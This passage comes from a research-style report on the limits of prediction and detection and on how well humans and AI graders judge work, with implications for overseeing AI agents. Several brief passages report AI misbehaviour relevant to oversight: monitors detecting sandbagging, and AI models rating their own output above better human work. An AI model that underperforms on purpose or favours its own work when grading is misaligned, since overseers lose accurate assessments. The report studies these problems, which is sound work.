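The contest's researchers also estimated the ceiling by simulating the randomness of conception and pregnancy to see how well someone could predict births if nothing else were left to chance. The resulting F1 was between 0.86 and 0.94 for the survey and between 0.88 and 0.96 for the registers. The real ceiling must be lower, because couples also separate or change their minds. The estimate is based on knowledge of how births come about, so it avoids the circular argument that an outcome must be unpredictable because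 everyone has failed to predict it.

Yan and Rahal expected administrative data to make life outcomes much more predictable, but that has not happened for births. They also note that chance matters more for predictions further ahead, so a person's vote at the next election is easier to predict than their vote three elections later. This limits what the studies of life outcomes imply for oversight, because a reviewer usually judges work that an agent has already done, and later chance events can't change the answer. Missing or coarse records are still a problem. A reviewer may miss misconduct if the log only briefly summarizes the agent's actions, just as the survey's four possible answers could not show how badly Hennessey and her mother got on.

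### Whether a defendant will reoffend

The most disputed tie between people and a machine is in predicting recidivism, or whether an offender will commit another crime. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) compared 400 people recruited online with COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to assess risk. Each person read short descriptions of 50 real defendants and predicted which of them would reoffend within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS was right 65% of the time.

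A formula with two inputs also did about as well as COMPAS, which has 137. *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), an announcement from Dartmouth, the researchers' university, lists the two inputs as age and number of prior convictions. According to *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk*, several commentators have cited the study to argue that instruments like COMPAS are no more accurate than lay people.

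Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, replied that the tie depended on the experiment's design. Participants were told after every answer whether they were right, which judges seldom are. The descriptions also contained only five facts, all of them relevant. Because 48% of the defendants had reoffended, a person who assumed even odds was close to the true rate. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment, giving feedback to only some participants, and then asked about violent crime, for which police had rearrested 11% of the defendants.

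| Method of prediction | Any rearrest (48% of cases) | Violent rearrest (11% of cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| Lay people without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 68% | 89% |
| Predicting that nobody reoffends | 52% | 89% |

The people predicted violent crime much less accurately than the machines did, especially without feedback, because they overestimated the risk even though they were told in the instructions how rare rearrest was. But the machines' 89% accuracy was no better than predicting that nobody would reoffend.

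Two other datasets provide better evidence for the machines. Lin and colleagues gave some participants ten more facts about each defendant, such as employment and drinking problems. The extra facts hardly changed how well people ranked the defendants by risk, but they improved the ranking by logistic regression. In one dataset, 9% of the offenders had returned to prison. The half that participants considered riskiest contained 58% of those who returned, compared with the 50% expected from random selection. The half ranked riskiest by an existing checklist contained 74%, and the half ranked riskiest by the researchers' own formula contained 80%. So the original tie arose partly because the short descriptions gave a formula too little information to improve much on people's predictions.

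Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and algorithms, conclude that comparisons between the two give mixed results. They think lay people's good performance in Dressel and Farid's study was probably an artefact of its design, which gave participants immediate feedback. But the table shows that people without feedback still scored 62% on the original kind of case, only three points below COMPAS, which is a reason to doubt that explanation. The even split between reoffenders and others and the short list of relevant facts probably mattered more.

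None of these experiments used judges or probation officers, so they provide little evidence about expert accuracy. Studies of real judges are limited in a different way, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an analysis of bail decisions by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), who addressed this by using the random assignment of cases to stricter and more lenient judges. In their simulations, following an algorithm could have cut crime, mostly failure to appear in court, by up to 24.7%, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. Even a model trained to imitate the judges did better than the judges. However, another study in the review found that a widely used risk score misclassified more defendants than judges did.

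Recidivism algorithms seem to have levelled off. Across studies of six instruments for pretrial decisions, the AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, and the evidence that machine learning improves on older formulas is mixed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that the inputs are too few and too simple for complex methods to help much. The outcome data are also noisy, because police never learn of many crimes and rearrest depends partly on how heavily they patrol an area. Limited inputs and noisy outcomes therefore fit the evidence better than weak methods as explanations for the plateau. The plateau does not by itself make automation pointless, because a modest improvement in ranking defendants by risk can still change many bail decisions.

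### Depression from brain scans

Psychiatrists diagnose depression by talking to patients, and they aren't expected to diagnose it from a brain scan. Researchers have hoped that machine learning would find a pattern in these scans, as it did in the retina. *A Systematic Evaluation of Machine Learning–Based Biomarkers for Major Depressive Disorder* (Winter, Blanke and colleagues, 2024) describes training and testing 4 million models on data from 856 people with current or past depression and 945 without. The data included several types of brain scan and a genetic risk score.

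Average accuracy ranged from 48.1% to 62.0%, depending on the type of data. Calling everyone healthy would have been right 52.5% of the time. Combining the types of scan did not help, and neither did separating people by age, sex, treatment or whether they had recovered.

The search was so wide that a weak method is unlikely to explain the low accuracy. Noisy measurement also seems unlikely to be the main cause, because accuracy did not significantly improve when the researchers simulated perfect reliability. The scans may contain almost no signal, or the study may have had too few examples to find a useful one. Identifying sex from retinal photographs had also looked barely feasible with 2,000 or 3,000 training images. With 1,801 participants, Winter and colleagues could show that no useful marker was within reach of a study of that size, but not whether 100,000 scans would be enough to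 find one.

Gallo, El-Gazzar and colleagues (2023), in *Functional connectivity signatures of major depressive disorder*, used two other collections, with 2,338 and 1,039 people. They achieved 61% accuracy, compared with an average of 84% in earlier small studies, according to *Large Machine-Learning Study Searches for Diagnostic Biomarkers in Major Depressive Disorder* (2023), a summary by BBRF, a charity that funds psychiatric research. Gallo's team called the drop paradoxical, because models normally improve with more data, and attributed it to how much depression varies between patients.

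Chance and selective publication probably explain part of it too. If a model's true accuracy is 60%, a test on 40 people will show 70% or better about one time in eight, and a study with that result is easier to publish than one that finds nothing.

### Leaked test data

A model can also wrongly appear to have passed a plateau because of data leakage, which occurs when it learns from information it would not have in real use, often because test cases were included in the training data. Suppose a model is right on 60% of new cases, but a fifth of the test cases are copies of training cases that it has memorised. It will score 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%, and may seem to outperform experts who score 65%.

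*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) collected reviews that had found such errors in 17 fields, affecting 329 papers. One review of neuropsychiatry, the field that includes depression scans, found errors in 53 of 100 papers. A radiology review found them in all 62 papers it examined.

Kapoor and Narayanan then re-examined research on predicting civil wars, where many people believed that complex models far outperformed logistic regression. Every paper that claimed this had leaked data. With the errors corrected, the complex models did not do substantially better than decades-old formulas. None of the errors was visible in the papers, so forecasters who rely on published comparisons cannot detect leakage by reading carefully. The safest evidence comes from contests like the Fragile Families Challenge, where the organisers hold the test answers.

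Oversight data leak easily between training and test sets. If ten logs come from the same agent working on the same task and seven are in the training set, a monitor can recognise the task in the other three. Putting all logs from one task on the same side of the split prevents this.

### Finding the cause of a plateau

A learning curve is the simplest way to check for a shortage of examples. The analyst trains the same model on increasing amounts of data, say 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 cases, and measures its error each time on the same unseen cases. The error often follows a curve of the form

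error(n) = a + b / n^c

where n is the number of training cases and a is the level at which the error would flatten out. Suppose c is 0.5 and the error falls from 40% with 1,000 cases to 35% with 4,000. Quadrupling the data halves the part of the error above a, so a must be 30%. Another quadrupling should bring the error to 32.5%, and no amount of data would bring it below 30%.

That limit applies only to the model and inputs used. A different model may have a lower one, so it helps to draw curves for several methods. If they flatten at about the same level, a weak method is less likely to be the cause. A model that fits the training cases almost perfectly but fails on new ones probably needs more examples or fewer inputs. If a model cannot fit even the training cases, either it is too simple or the inputs contain no pattern to learn.

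Yan and Rahal expect performance to rise as relevant information accumulates, but they warn that it may rise in jumps. So a curve that looks flat between 500 and 2,000 cases is weak evidence about performance at 1 million.

To test for missing information, the analyst adds an input while keeping the cases and method the same. If accuracy rises, as it did for sandbagging when METR's monitors could read the agents' reasoning, the earlier inputs were limiting it. If accuracy does not rise, the new input may be irrelevant, or the model may have too few cases to learn how to use it. Lundberg and colleagues point out that extra inputs can lower the irreducible error while raising the learning error, so it is better to add one input that is likely to matter than many less promising ones.

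Noise in the outcomes requires a separate check, because neither more cases nor more inputs will remove it. The analyst can measure the outcome twice for a sample of cases. If the two measurements correlate at 0.7 and their errors are random and independent, no model can account for more than 70% of the variation in either one. An R² of 0.65 would then be close to the limit, but noise alone would not explain an R² of 0.2.

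## Detecting AI-written text, fake media and lies

A learning curve predicts a model's future accuracy only if future cases resemble past ones. AI-written text and fabricated media keep changing, because companies keep releasing new generators and some of the people who use them try to avoid detection. This causes distribution shift, which means that the cases a detector is used on differ from those it was built or tested on. A human or machine score on these tasks therefore applies only to the time of the test. Lies change more slowly, but they differ so much between settings that lie detectors have a similar problem.

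### Ordinary readers

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, asked 4,600 people whether a person or a language model had written profiles from job, dating and home-rental sites. In the three main experiments, people were right 50% to 52% of the time. Paying them for correct answers or telling them the answer after each profile made almost no difference.

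The readers agreed with one another slightly more than they would have by chance, because they relied on the same false cues. For example, they took grammatical mistakes as a sign that a machine had written the profile, although the human profiles contained more of them. Jakesch and colleagues then asked other people only whether each profile was nonsensical or repetitive. A simple rule based on those answers identified the source 58.8% of the time, so the profiles contained some evidence that the readers had not used.

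Feedback can help people find such evidence. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short texts, one written by a human and one by OpenAI's GPT-4o. People who learned the answer after each pair chose correctly 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who did not. Without feedback, people made the most mistakes when they felt most certain. Feedback may have helped here but not with Jakesch's readers because two texts are easier to compare side by side, or because GPT-4o's writing had more noticeable patterns.

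Most people never get such feedback, and they have not improved on their own. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people could not distinguish AI-written news texts from human-written ones.

### Readers who know the models

Some readers are far better at spotting AI-written text. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers to read newspaper and magazine articles, half of them AI-written. On the first 60 articles, four people who did not use language models for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones. A fifth person, who edited AI text every day, was almost always right. Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds and gave these five experts another 240 articles. The experts never learned which of their answers were wrong, yet their majority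 verdict was wrong on only 1 of the 300 articles. Russell and colleagues picked the first expert after seeing that person's score, which could have inflated the result for the first 60 articles but not for the other 240.

Testing experts instead of non-experts reverses the forecast. The non-experts' true-positive rate was only 5 percentage points higher than their false-positive rate, so a forecaster who saw only their scores might have concluded that the articles contained almost no evidence of who wrote them. The gap for the experts' majority verdict was 99 points, which implies a total variation distance of about 0.99 between the human-written and AI-written articles. The articles therefore contained nearly all the information a perfect detector would need.

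Detectors varied widely in how well they used that information. Pangram, a commercial detector, nearly matched the experts at its best setting, catching 99% of the AI articles and wrongly flagging 4 of the 150 human ones. GPTZero, another commercial product, caught 85%, and three open-source detectors caught between 15% and 80%.

The type of expertise also matters, since experience with applicants' writing seems to help much less than experience with the writing of language models. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) found that five admissions officers reached an AUROC of only 0.70 when judging which essays were AI-written. One officer gave nearly every essay the same rating. GPTZero's labels served as the ground truth, so its errors may have lowered the officers' score a little.

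Even well-chosen experts can become less accurate when a newer model writes the text. One of Russell's five experts caught between 87% and 100% of the AI articles in the first three batches, but only 17% of those written by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model. That expert had relied on a sign of human writing that o1-pro could reproduce. The majority verdict remained almost as accurate because the other four experts looked for different signs.

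### Tests of text detectors

False positives matter most, because a false accusation of using AI can do a lot of harm in a school or a workplace. Researchers can measure them reliably with texts written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which were almost certainly written by people.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, used 1,992 such passages in six genres. They chose each detector's threshold using the test passages, which overstates every detector's accuracy. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the detector versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages by 99 authors. Isley and colleagues ran two detectors on applications to a master's programme. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports a test on 20,100 web pages from a period when AI text was rare. The largest recent comparison is *Frontier models need only one text to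 unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026). One author works for Pangram's maker, so it is not an independent test of that product.

| Test | Human-written material | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 passages, range across genres | 0–0.8% | 0–2.4% | 0–2.2% |
| Isley and colleagues | Applicants with at least one essay flagged | 0.3% | 0.8% | not tested |
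| Epoch AI | 495 passages | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 20,100 web pages | 0.01% | not tested | not tested |
| Desai and colleagues | 9,687 English documents | 0% | not tested | not tested |

The applicants' figures look high partly because each person submitted five essays. If errors are independent, an error rate of 0.8% per applicant means about 0.16% per essay. Zero errors in 495 passages is compatible with a true error rate of about 0.6%, so the larger tests are more informative. If 10,000 honest students each submitted one essay, an error rate of 0.01% would produce one false accusation, while 3.8% would produce 380.

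The detectors also catch most AI text. Epoch AI used simple requests to get 297 passages from three recent models, and no detector missed more than two. When the models wrote in a way that made their text harder to recognise, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of it.

General-purpose language models can now do the same job without special training. Desai and colleagues gave them a document and plain instructions, with no examples. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts, the same share as Pangram, and flagged only one of the 9,687 human documents. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, from 2024, identified who wrote the prose with 55% accuracy, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, did so with 94% accuracy. Across 61 models, accuracy correlated at 0.94 with a measure of general capability. A forecaster who relied on GPT-4o's performance in 2024 would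 have badly underestimated the models of 2026, and could not have corrected the mistake by looking at ordinary readers' scores, which stayed near chance.

These low error rates apply mainly to English. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a public detector trained on English flagged 81.4% of human-written Kazakh passages as AI-written. Its AUROC was 0.29, so it usually gave human text a higher AI score than AI text. A model trained on labelled Kazakh passages reached an AUROC of 0.998, and 0.984 on text from generators not seen in training.

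The near-perfect scores also apply mainly to texts that are entirely human or entirely AI-written. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 1,000 published articles, half of which an earlier version of Pangram had flagged. The two detectors disagreed on 118. Nobody knows which was right, because newspapers rarely disclose how they use AI.

AI-written text is hard to detect partly because definitions of it differ. The benchmarks that Desai and colleagues used count a human text as AI prose once a model has edited it, even in a set where the typical edit changed only 2% of the words. Pangram applies its AI-assisted label only to heavier editing. A more accurate detector would not settle which definition to use, so a school has to decide which kinds of help it forbids before it can measure how often a detector is wrong.

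### Fabricated images, audio and video

People do about as badly with deepfakes, which are images, recordings and videos fabricated or altered with AI. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy was about 56%, and the confidence interval included 50%. In *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, a review of 40 studies, people beat the AI models in some studies and lost to them in others. Attempts to train people had mixed results.

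Deepfake detectors that do well in the laboratory can fail outside it. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open-source detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024, either on social media or through a free checking service. The detectors' AUROC fell from between 0.87 and 1.00 on the datasets their developers had used to between 0.43 and 0.63 on this material, and several did no better than guessing.

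The new material still contained a detectable signal. When Chandra and colleagues retrained the detectors on 60% of it, the best accuracy on the rest was 75% for video and 86% for audio. The best commercial products reached 78% for video, 89% for audio and 82% for images. One simple image detector had reached only 63% after retraining, but Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, raised this to 81% with better settings, so weak training had caused much of its low accuracy.

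Chandra and colleagues conclude that machines still fall short of human forensic analysts, whose accuracy they estimate at 90% or more. They inferred this figure, without testing the analysts, from a check in which two labellers disagreed on fewer than 10% of items. But two labellers can agree and both be wrong. The labellers also looked up original sources and read fact-checkers' reports, while the detectors had only the file, so the labellers' accuracy doesn't show that the detectors could match it.

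Other features of the dataset affect the machines' scores. Users tended to submit items they could not judge themselves, which makes the test harder than a random sample would be, but the researchers left out items they could not label, which makes it easier. For some recordings, the researchers relied partly on the verdicts of commercial detectors, so the 89% for audio is probably too high.

*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), which also presents its own detection system, cites audits of commercial tools and several other tests on circulating material that show the same gap. In one of these tests, the accuracy of leading detectors fell close to chance on images chosen because they deceive people. How hard an image was for people therefore helped predict whether it would fool the detectors, even though people's average score was a poor guide to machines' overall accuracy.

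### Lies

In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of about 200 studies and found that people correctly judge whether someone is lying 54% of the time. People recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because they tend to believe what others tell them.

Classifiers trained on written statements do better when the test statements resemble the training ones. *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models* (Loconte, Russo and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model trained on true and false statements about opinions, memories and plans. It was right about 80% of the time when its training covered all three kinds, but did little better than chance when trained on two kinds and tested on the third. The model had apparently learned patterns specific to how people lie about each subject.

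Adding a human judge can remove a classifier's advantage. In one experiment, a classifier alone identified liars and truth-tellers with 69% accuracy. When human judges saw its classifications and could overrule them, accuracy fell to chance. Judges who could only adjust the classifications within fixed limits were no more accurate than the classifier alone.

PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports a newer experiment by Loconte, Monaro and colleagues in which people tended to reject the AI's verdict when it labelled someone a liar with high confidence. The researchers suggest that people are reluctant to make false accusations because of the social consequences. The task was hypothetical and offered no reward for accuracy, so people might behave differently in a real investigation.

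Their reluctance may be sensible where lies are rare. If 10% of statements are lies and a classifier correctly labels 69% of lies and 69% of truthful statements, four in five of the statements it flags as lies will be truthful. A judge who overruled most of those flags would be right more often than the classifier.

### Similar human scores, different machine scores

Ordinary people score between 50% and 56% on all three tasks. Machine performance ranges from nearly perfect to near chance.

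| | AI-written text | Fake media | Written lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 50–55% correct | about 56% correct | about 54% correct |
| Machines, familiar cases | Best detectors miss few AI texts and rarely flag human ones | AUROC 0.87–1.00 | about 70–80% correct |
| Machines, unfamiliar cases | Small losses on new models, large ones in some languages | AUROC 0.43–0.63 | near chance |

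One reason is that the signal differs in strength. Text from a language model has patterns that recur throughout, so a passage of several hundred words contains many small pieces of evidence. Fabricated media also contain traces, but these vary with the method of fabrication and may affect only part of a file. Chandra and colleagues found that video detectors were much less accurate when only some of the faces were fake. Lies have the weakest signal, since no known feature of language reliably marks a lie in every setting.

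The three tasks differ just as much in how easily researchers can get labels they know are correct. A developer can generate any amount of AI text, and archives hold vast amounts of human-written text from before 2022. Developers can also fabricate images and videos, but these may not resemble the fakes that circulate online, and investigators take a long time to label media from actual circulation. Psychologists can ask volunteers to lie, so they know which statements are false, but the volunteers have little at stake. Outside the laboratory, people seldom establish for certain whether someone lied.

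Whether a classifier stays accurate depends more on how quickly its developer can get new labelled examples than on how quickly the fakes or lies change. In Russell's experiment, GPTZero caught nearly all the articles from GPT-4o but only 77% of those from o1-pro. By June 2026, an updated version caught 295 of the 297 passages that Epoch AI had generated with newer models using simple prompts. When a new language model comes out, a detector's developer can collect thousands of labelled examples within a day. When a new way of fabricating video appears, the developer may have to wait until investigators have identified enough real cases. Jabarian and Imas expect their own results to go out of date and recommend regular public audits of detectors. The ways people lie probably change much more slowly, but this is little help if nobody can supply reliable examples from the setting where the classifier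 will be used.

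## Experiments on judging the quality of AI work

Nobody has correct labels for the quality of a legal memo or a sales plan, whereas developers of text detectors can easily get correct labels for their task. Developers usually substitute an expert's opinion and build AI graders (models that score the quality or correctness of a piece of work) to reproduce it. Most experiments on AI graders therefore compare how often the grader matches an expert's verdict with how often two experts match each other.

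### Professional work

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) measured both for a wide range of office work in *GDPval*. They collected 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, along with an experienced professional's finished work for each task. The tasks take an experienced professional seven hours on average. For 220 of them, other experts from the same occupation compared the professional's work with a model's, without being told which was which, and picked the better one or called a tie. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

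Opposite verdicts counted as no agreement, and a tie paired with a win counted as half agreement. On this measure, the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, and an automated grader built on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 65.7%.

The grader agrees with the experts almost as often as they agree with each other, but neither rate is far above the 50% expected by chance. If every comparison has a right answer, there are no ties and errors are independent, the experts' 70.8% agreement implies that each expert is right about 82% of the time, and the grader's agreement with them implies that it is right about 74% of the time. Many comparisons probably have no single right answer, because the experts also weighed style and layout.

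Both agreement rates were highest for the weaker models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's. Graders also agree more often by chance when one side wins nearly every comparison. Agreement will therefore tend to fall as models catch up with professionals, even if the graders are as good as before. The best model in the study, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons, and later models are much stronger.

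The 65.7% figure also excludes 12 of the 220 tasks, which the grader could not assess reliably, for instance because they required internet access. OpenAI released the grader as a low-cost substitute for human experts but still recommends expert grading.

### Judging against a written standard

Experts can agree more often if they first settle what to look for. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI, which builds evaluations of AI models, does this for answers about the news. Its staff interviewed senior experts about specific AI answers and turned their reasoning into written rules. One rule sorts every cited source into one of six types, such as scholarly or commercial. Another, for neutrality, is a flowchart that starts from the kind of question asked, so a model that argues one side at the user's request still counts as neutral.

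Two experts who had not written the rules then labelled the same answers separately, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. Where the two agreed too rarely, the team revised the rules. Once the rules were final, the team adjusted an AI judge to match the labels on one set of answers as closely as possible, then tested it on another.

| Judgement | Agreement between two experts (Krippendorff's α) | AI judge against the settled labels (F1) |
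|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Neutral or not | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| State-controlled source or not | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The two columns use different scales, so we can't tell from them whether the judge did better than an expert. The judge's best result came on a question where the experts' agreement was fairly low. That may be due to sampling chance, because few of the sources were state-controlled and the 95% interval for the experts' agreement runs from 0.52 to 0.83.

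Goldfarb and colleagues also had two AI coding agents write their own rules for source quality without expert help. The expert-guided judge agreed closely with the experts on which sources were bad (kappa 0.79), while the agents' versions reached only 0.30 and 0.03. The team concludes that a capable model cannot recover expert standards by itself. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody had told the agents what the experts counted as a bad source or shown them any labels. A person given the same instructions might also have invented a different scale. The expert-guided judge did much worse at scoring the sourcing of whole answers, where the correlation between its scores and the experts' was only 0.37.

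Forum AI was testing its own method, and its researchers acknowledge that expert consensus is not the same as truth and that another qualified panel might have set different standards. Still, the study gives a reason to think that expert agreement on a task is not fixed. Rewriting the instructions raised agreement among the political scientists in Nakamura's experiment, and Forum AI rewrote instructions as a routine step in building its judge.

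The grader in another study agreed with the experts much less closely. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked models to propose solutions to scientific problems that researchers later solved. GPT-5.4-mini, with access to web search, scored each proposal from 0 to 10 for originality, feasibility, technical detail and closeness to the method that worked. On 60 proposals, its scores had a correlation of 0.34 with human scores. With so few proposals, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.55.

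Wu and colleagues call this practically meaningful agreement and note that the grader's scores differed from the human raters' scores by only 0.75 points on average. That difference is small mainly because the scores hardly varied. If the grader's and humans' scores had about the same spread, the published figures imply that giving every proposal the same average score would have produced an error of about 0.7 points.

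We can't tell whether the grader or the scoring guide was at fault, because three people each scored a separate set of 20 proposals, so their agreement with each other was not measured. If their scores on the same proposals would have correlated at 0.35, the grader was about as good as a person and the guide was too vague. If they would have correlated at 0.9, the grader was poor. Having two people score the same proposals would have distinguished these cases with little extra work.

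### Mathematical proofs

Judging proofs depends much less on taste. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 judges mark 5,062 proofs as correct or incorrect. Six language models had written the proofs for competition problems. The judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it, and they had official solutions for comparison where these existed. They marked 43% of the proofs correct.

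Two judges marked about a tenth of the proofs and agreed 90.4% of the time. If their errors were independent, each judge was wrong about 5% of the time. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked a mistake, so clearer instructions could not have prevented them.

GPT-5's verdicts matched the human labels on 90.8% of proofs, about as often as two human judges agreed with each other (90.4%). Both figures measure agreement with fallible judges, not accuracy. A single human judge is right about 95% of the time, and so was GPT-5 if its errors were independent of the human judges' errors. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) mistakes the 90.4% for human accuracy and compares it with 85.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from an earlier version of the study.

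It is doubtful that the judges' errors are independent of the models' errors, because a model may also miss a subtle gap that a tired judge misses. After the first several hundred proofs, the judges also saw a list of possible problems written by another model, o4-mini. Dekoninck and colleagues found that this did not significantly change how much the judges agreed with o4-mini.

Another experiment tested how useful AI judgement was for choosing among several attempts at the same problem. Without selection, 26% of the proofs were correct. Standard ways of selecting the best attempt raised this to 36%, and a ranking method raised it to 47%. A company that wants better proofs learns more from this gain than from an agreement score.

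In 2025, judging prose was the only practical way to check most AI-written proofs. On one set of university-level problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved four times as many in ordinary prose as the best specialised model solved in Lean, a formal language whose proofs a program can check. By late 2026, AI systems were writing Lean proofs of new research results, so nobody had to judge whether each step of those proofs followed.

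People still have to check that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. If a mistake in a definition makes a theorem's conditions impossible to satisfy, the theorem is trivially true, and Lean will accept a proof that establishes nothing of interest. People must also check which unproved assumptions the proof uses, although Lean can list them. Olympiad competitors' 95% accuracy at finding gaps in prose proofs is almost no evidence of how well people or machines do these checks. A useful human baseline would be how often mathematicians notice that a formal statement differs from the claim in the paper. The Olympiad baseline remains relevant to AI-written mathematics that comes only in prose, as much of it still does.

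### How people miss defects

Human reviewers can score low even when they have all the information they need. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete short Python tasks with an AI coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but passed the automatic checks that participants had to run. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions.

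One task was to calculate what a member owed from a list of charges and refunds, and the agent's code ignored the refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal this error, because the balance should then be zero, but running the supplied example again would not.

Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39%. Most of the others had checked something, but often not the right thing.

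| Stage reached | Attempts (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted test. In five attempts, they had the evidence on the screen but did not understand what it meant.

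Participants' confidence did not indicate who had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 failed attempts, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company that asks reviewers to escalate only the cases they feel unsure about would therefore miss most of these defects. Time spent was a better indicator. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on attempts where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though part of that difference must have come from repairing the code.

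The 39% is a poor estimate of what careful experts could do. Only seven participants called themselves advanced programmers, and they fixed 57% of the defects, compared with 17% for the six beginners. Some participants said the tasks felt unimportant. After participants saw the results of their first three tasks, the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. The share also ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the defect, which the researchers had not expected from their pilot.

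The task description and the code together contained enough information to judge every case correctly, so the best attainable accuracy was close to 100%. People scored low because they did not think to test a particular requirement. An automated checker that writes a test for each requirement could do far better. Some participants did ask the agent to check its own code, but such a general request does not ensure that the agent tests the refunds.

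### Models that judge their own work

A model may also be biased towards its own output when asked to review it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on tasks from its daily work, and that the models preferred their own output to better human work. If a company let such a model choose between its own draft and an employee's, its mistakes would mostly favour its own draft.

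Epoch could see this because its staff had graded the work by hand. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an earlier report on the same project, explains that grading by hand takes more effort than running a standard benchmark. Hand grading also reveals differences that benchmarks miss. In the November tests, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

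Two of the older studies had similar results. The GPT-5-based grader in *GDPval* agreed less with experts when it assessed work by strong OpenAI models. *The Mathematician's Assistant* reports that models in the Open Proof Corpus were significantly worse at finding errors in their own proofs than in other models' proofs.

These results may have different causes. A model may favour text in its own style, in which case rewriting both pieces of work in neutral language would help. Or it may lack the knowledge needed to detect its mistake. A model that has learned a false lemma will use it when writing a proof and accept it when checking one, and rewriting the proof in another style will not help. A grader from another company could help with both problems, but perhaps only partly. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges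 gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

If models become better than experts at some kinds of work, experts will have to train graders for work that they cannot judge reliably themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) built a small-scale version of this situation in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, with a weak model in the place of the human expert. The experiment has five steps:

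1. Train a small, weak model on correct labels. It becomes the supervisor and makes many mistakes.
2. Have the supervisor label new cases.
3. Train a much stronger model, the student, on those faulty labels.
4. Train another copy of the strong model on correct labels, to see how well it can do.
5. Test all three on cases with known answers.

The result is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

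share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (strong model with correct labels − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the strong model with correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the strong model. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would recover none of it.

Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a supervisor model about as capable as GPT-2. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 did much better than its supervisor. When the training also encouraged GPT-4 to trust its own confident answers over the labels, it came close to the level of GPT-3.5, probably because it already had the relevant knowledge and the labels only had to indicate which question to answer. The task in the study closest to grading AI work was predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Results on that task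 were much worse, and ordinary training recovered only about 10% of the gap between the supervisor and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels.

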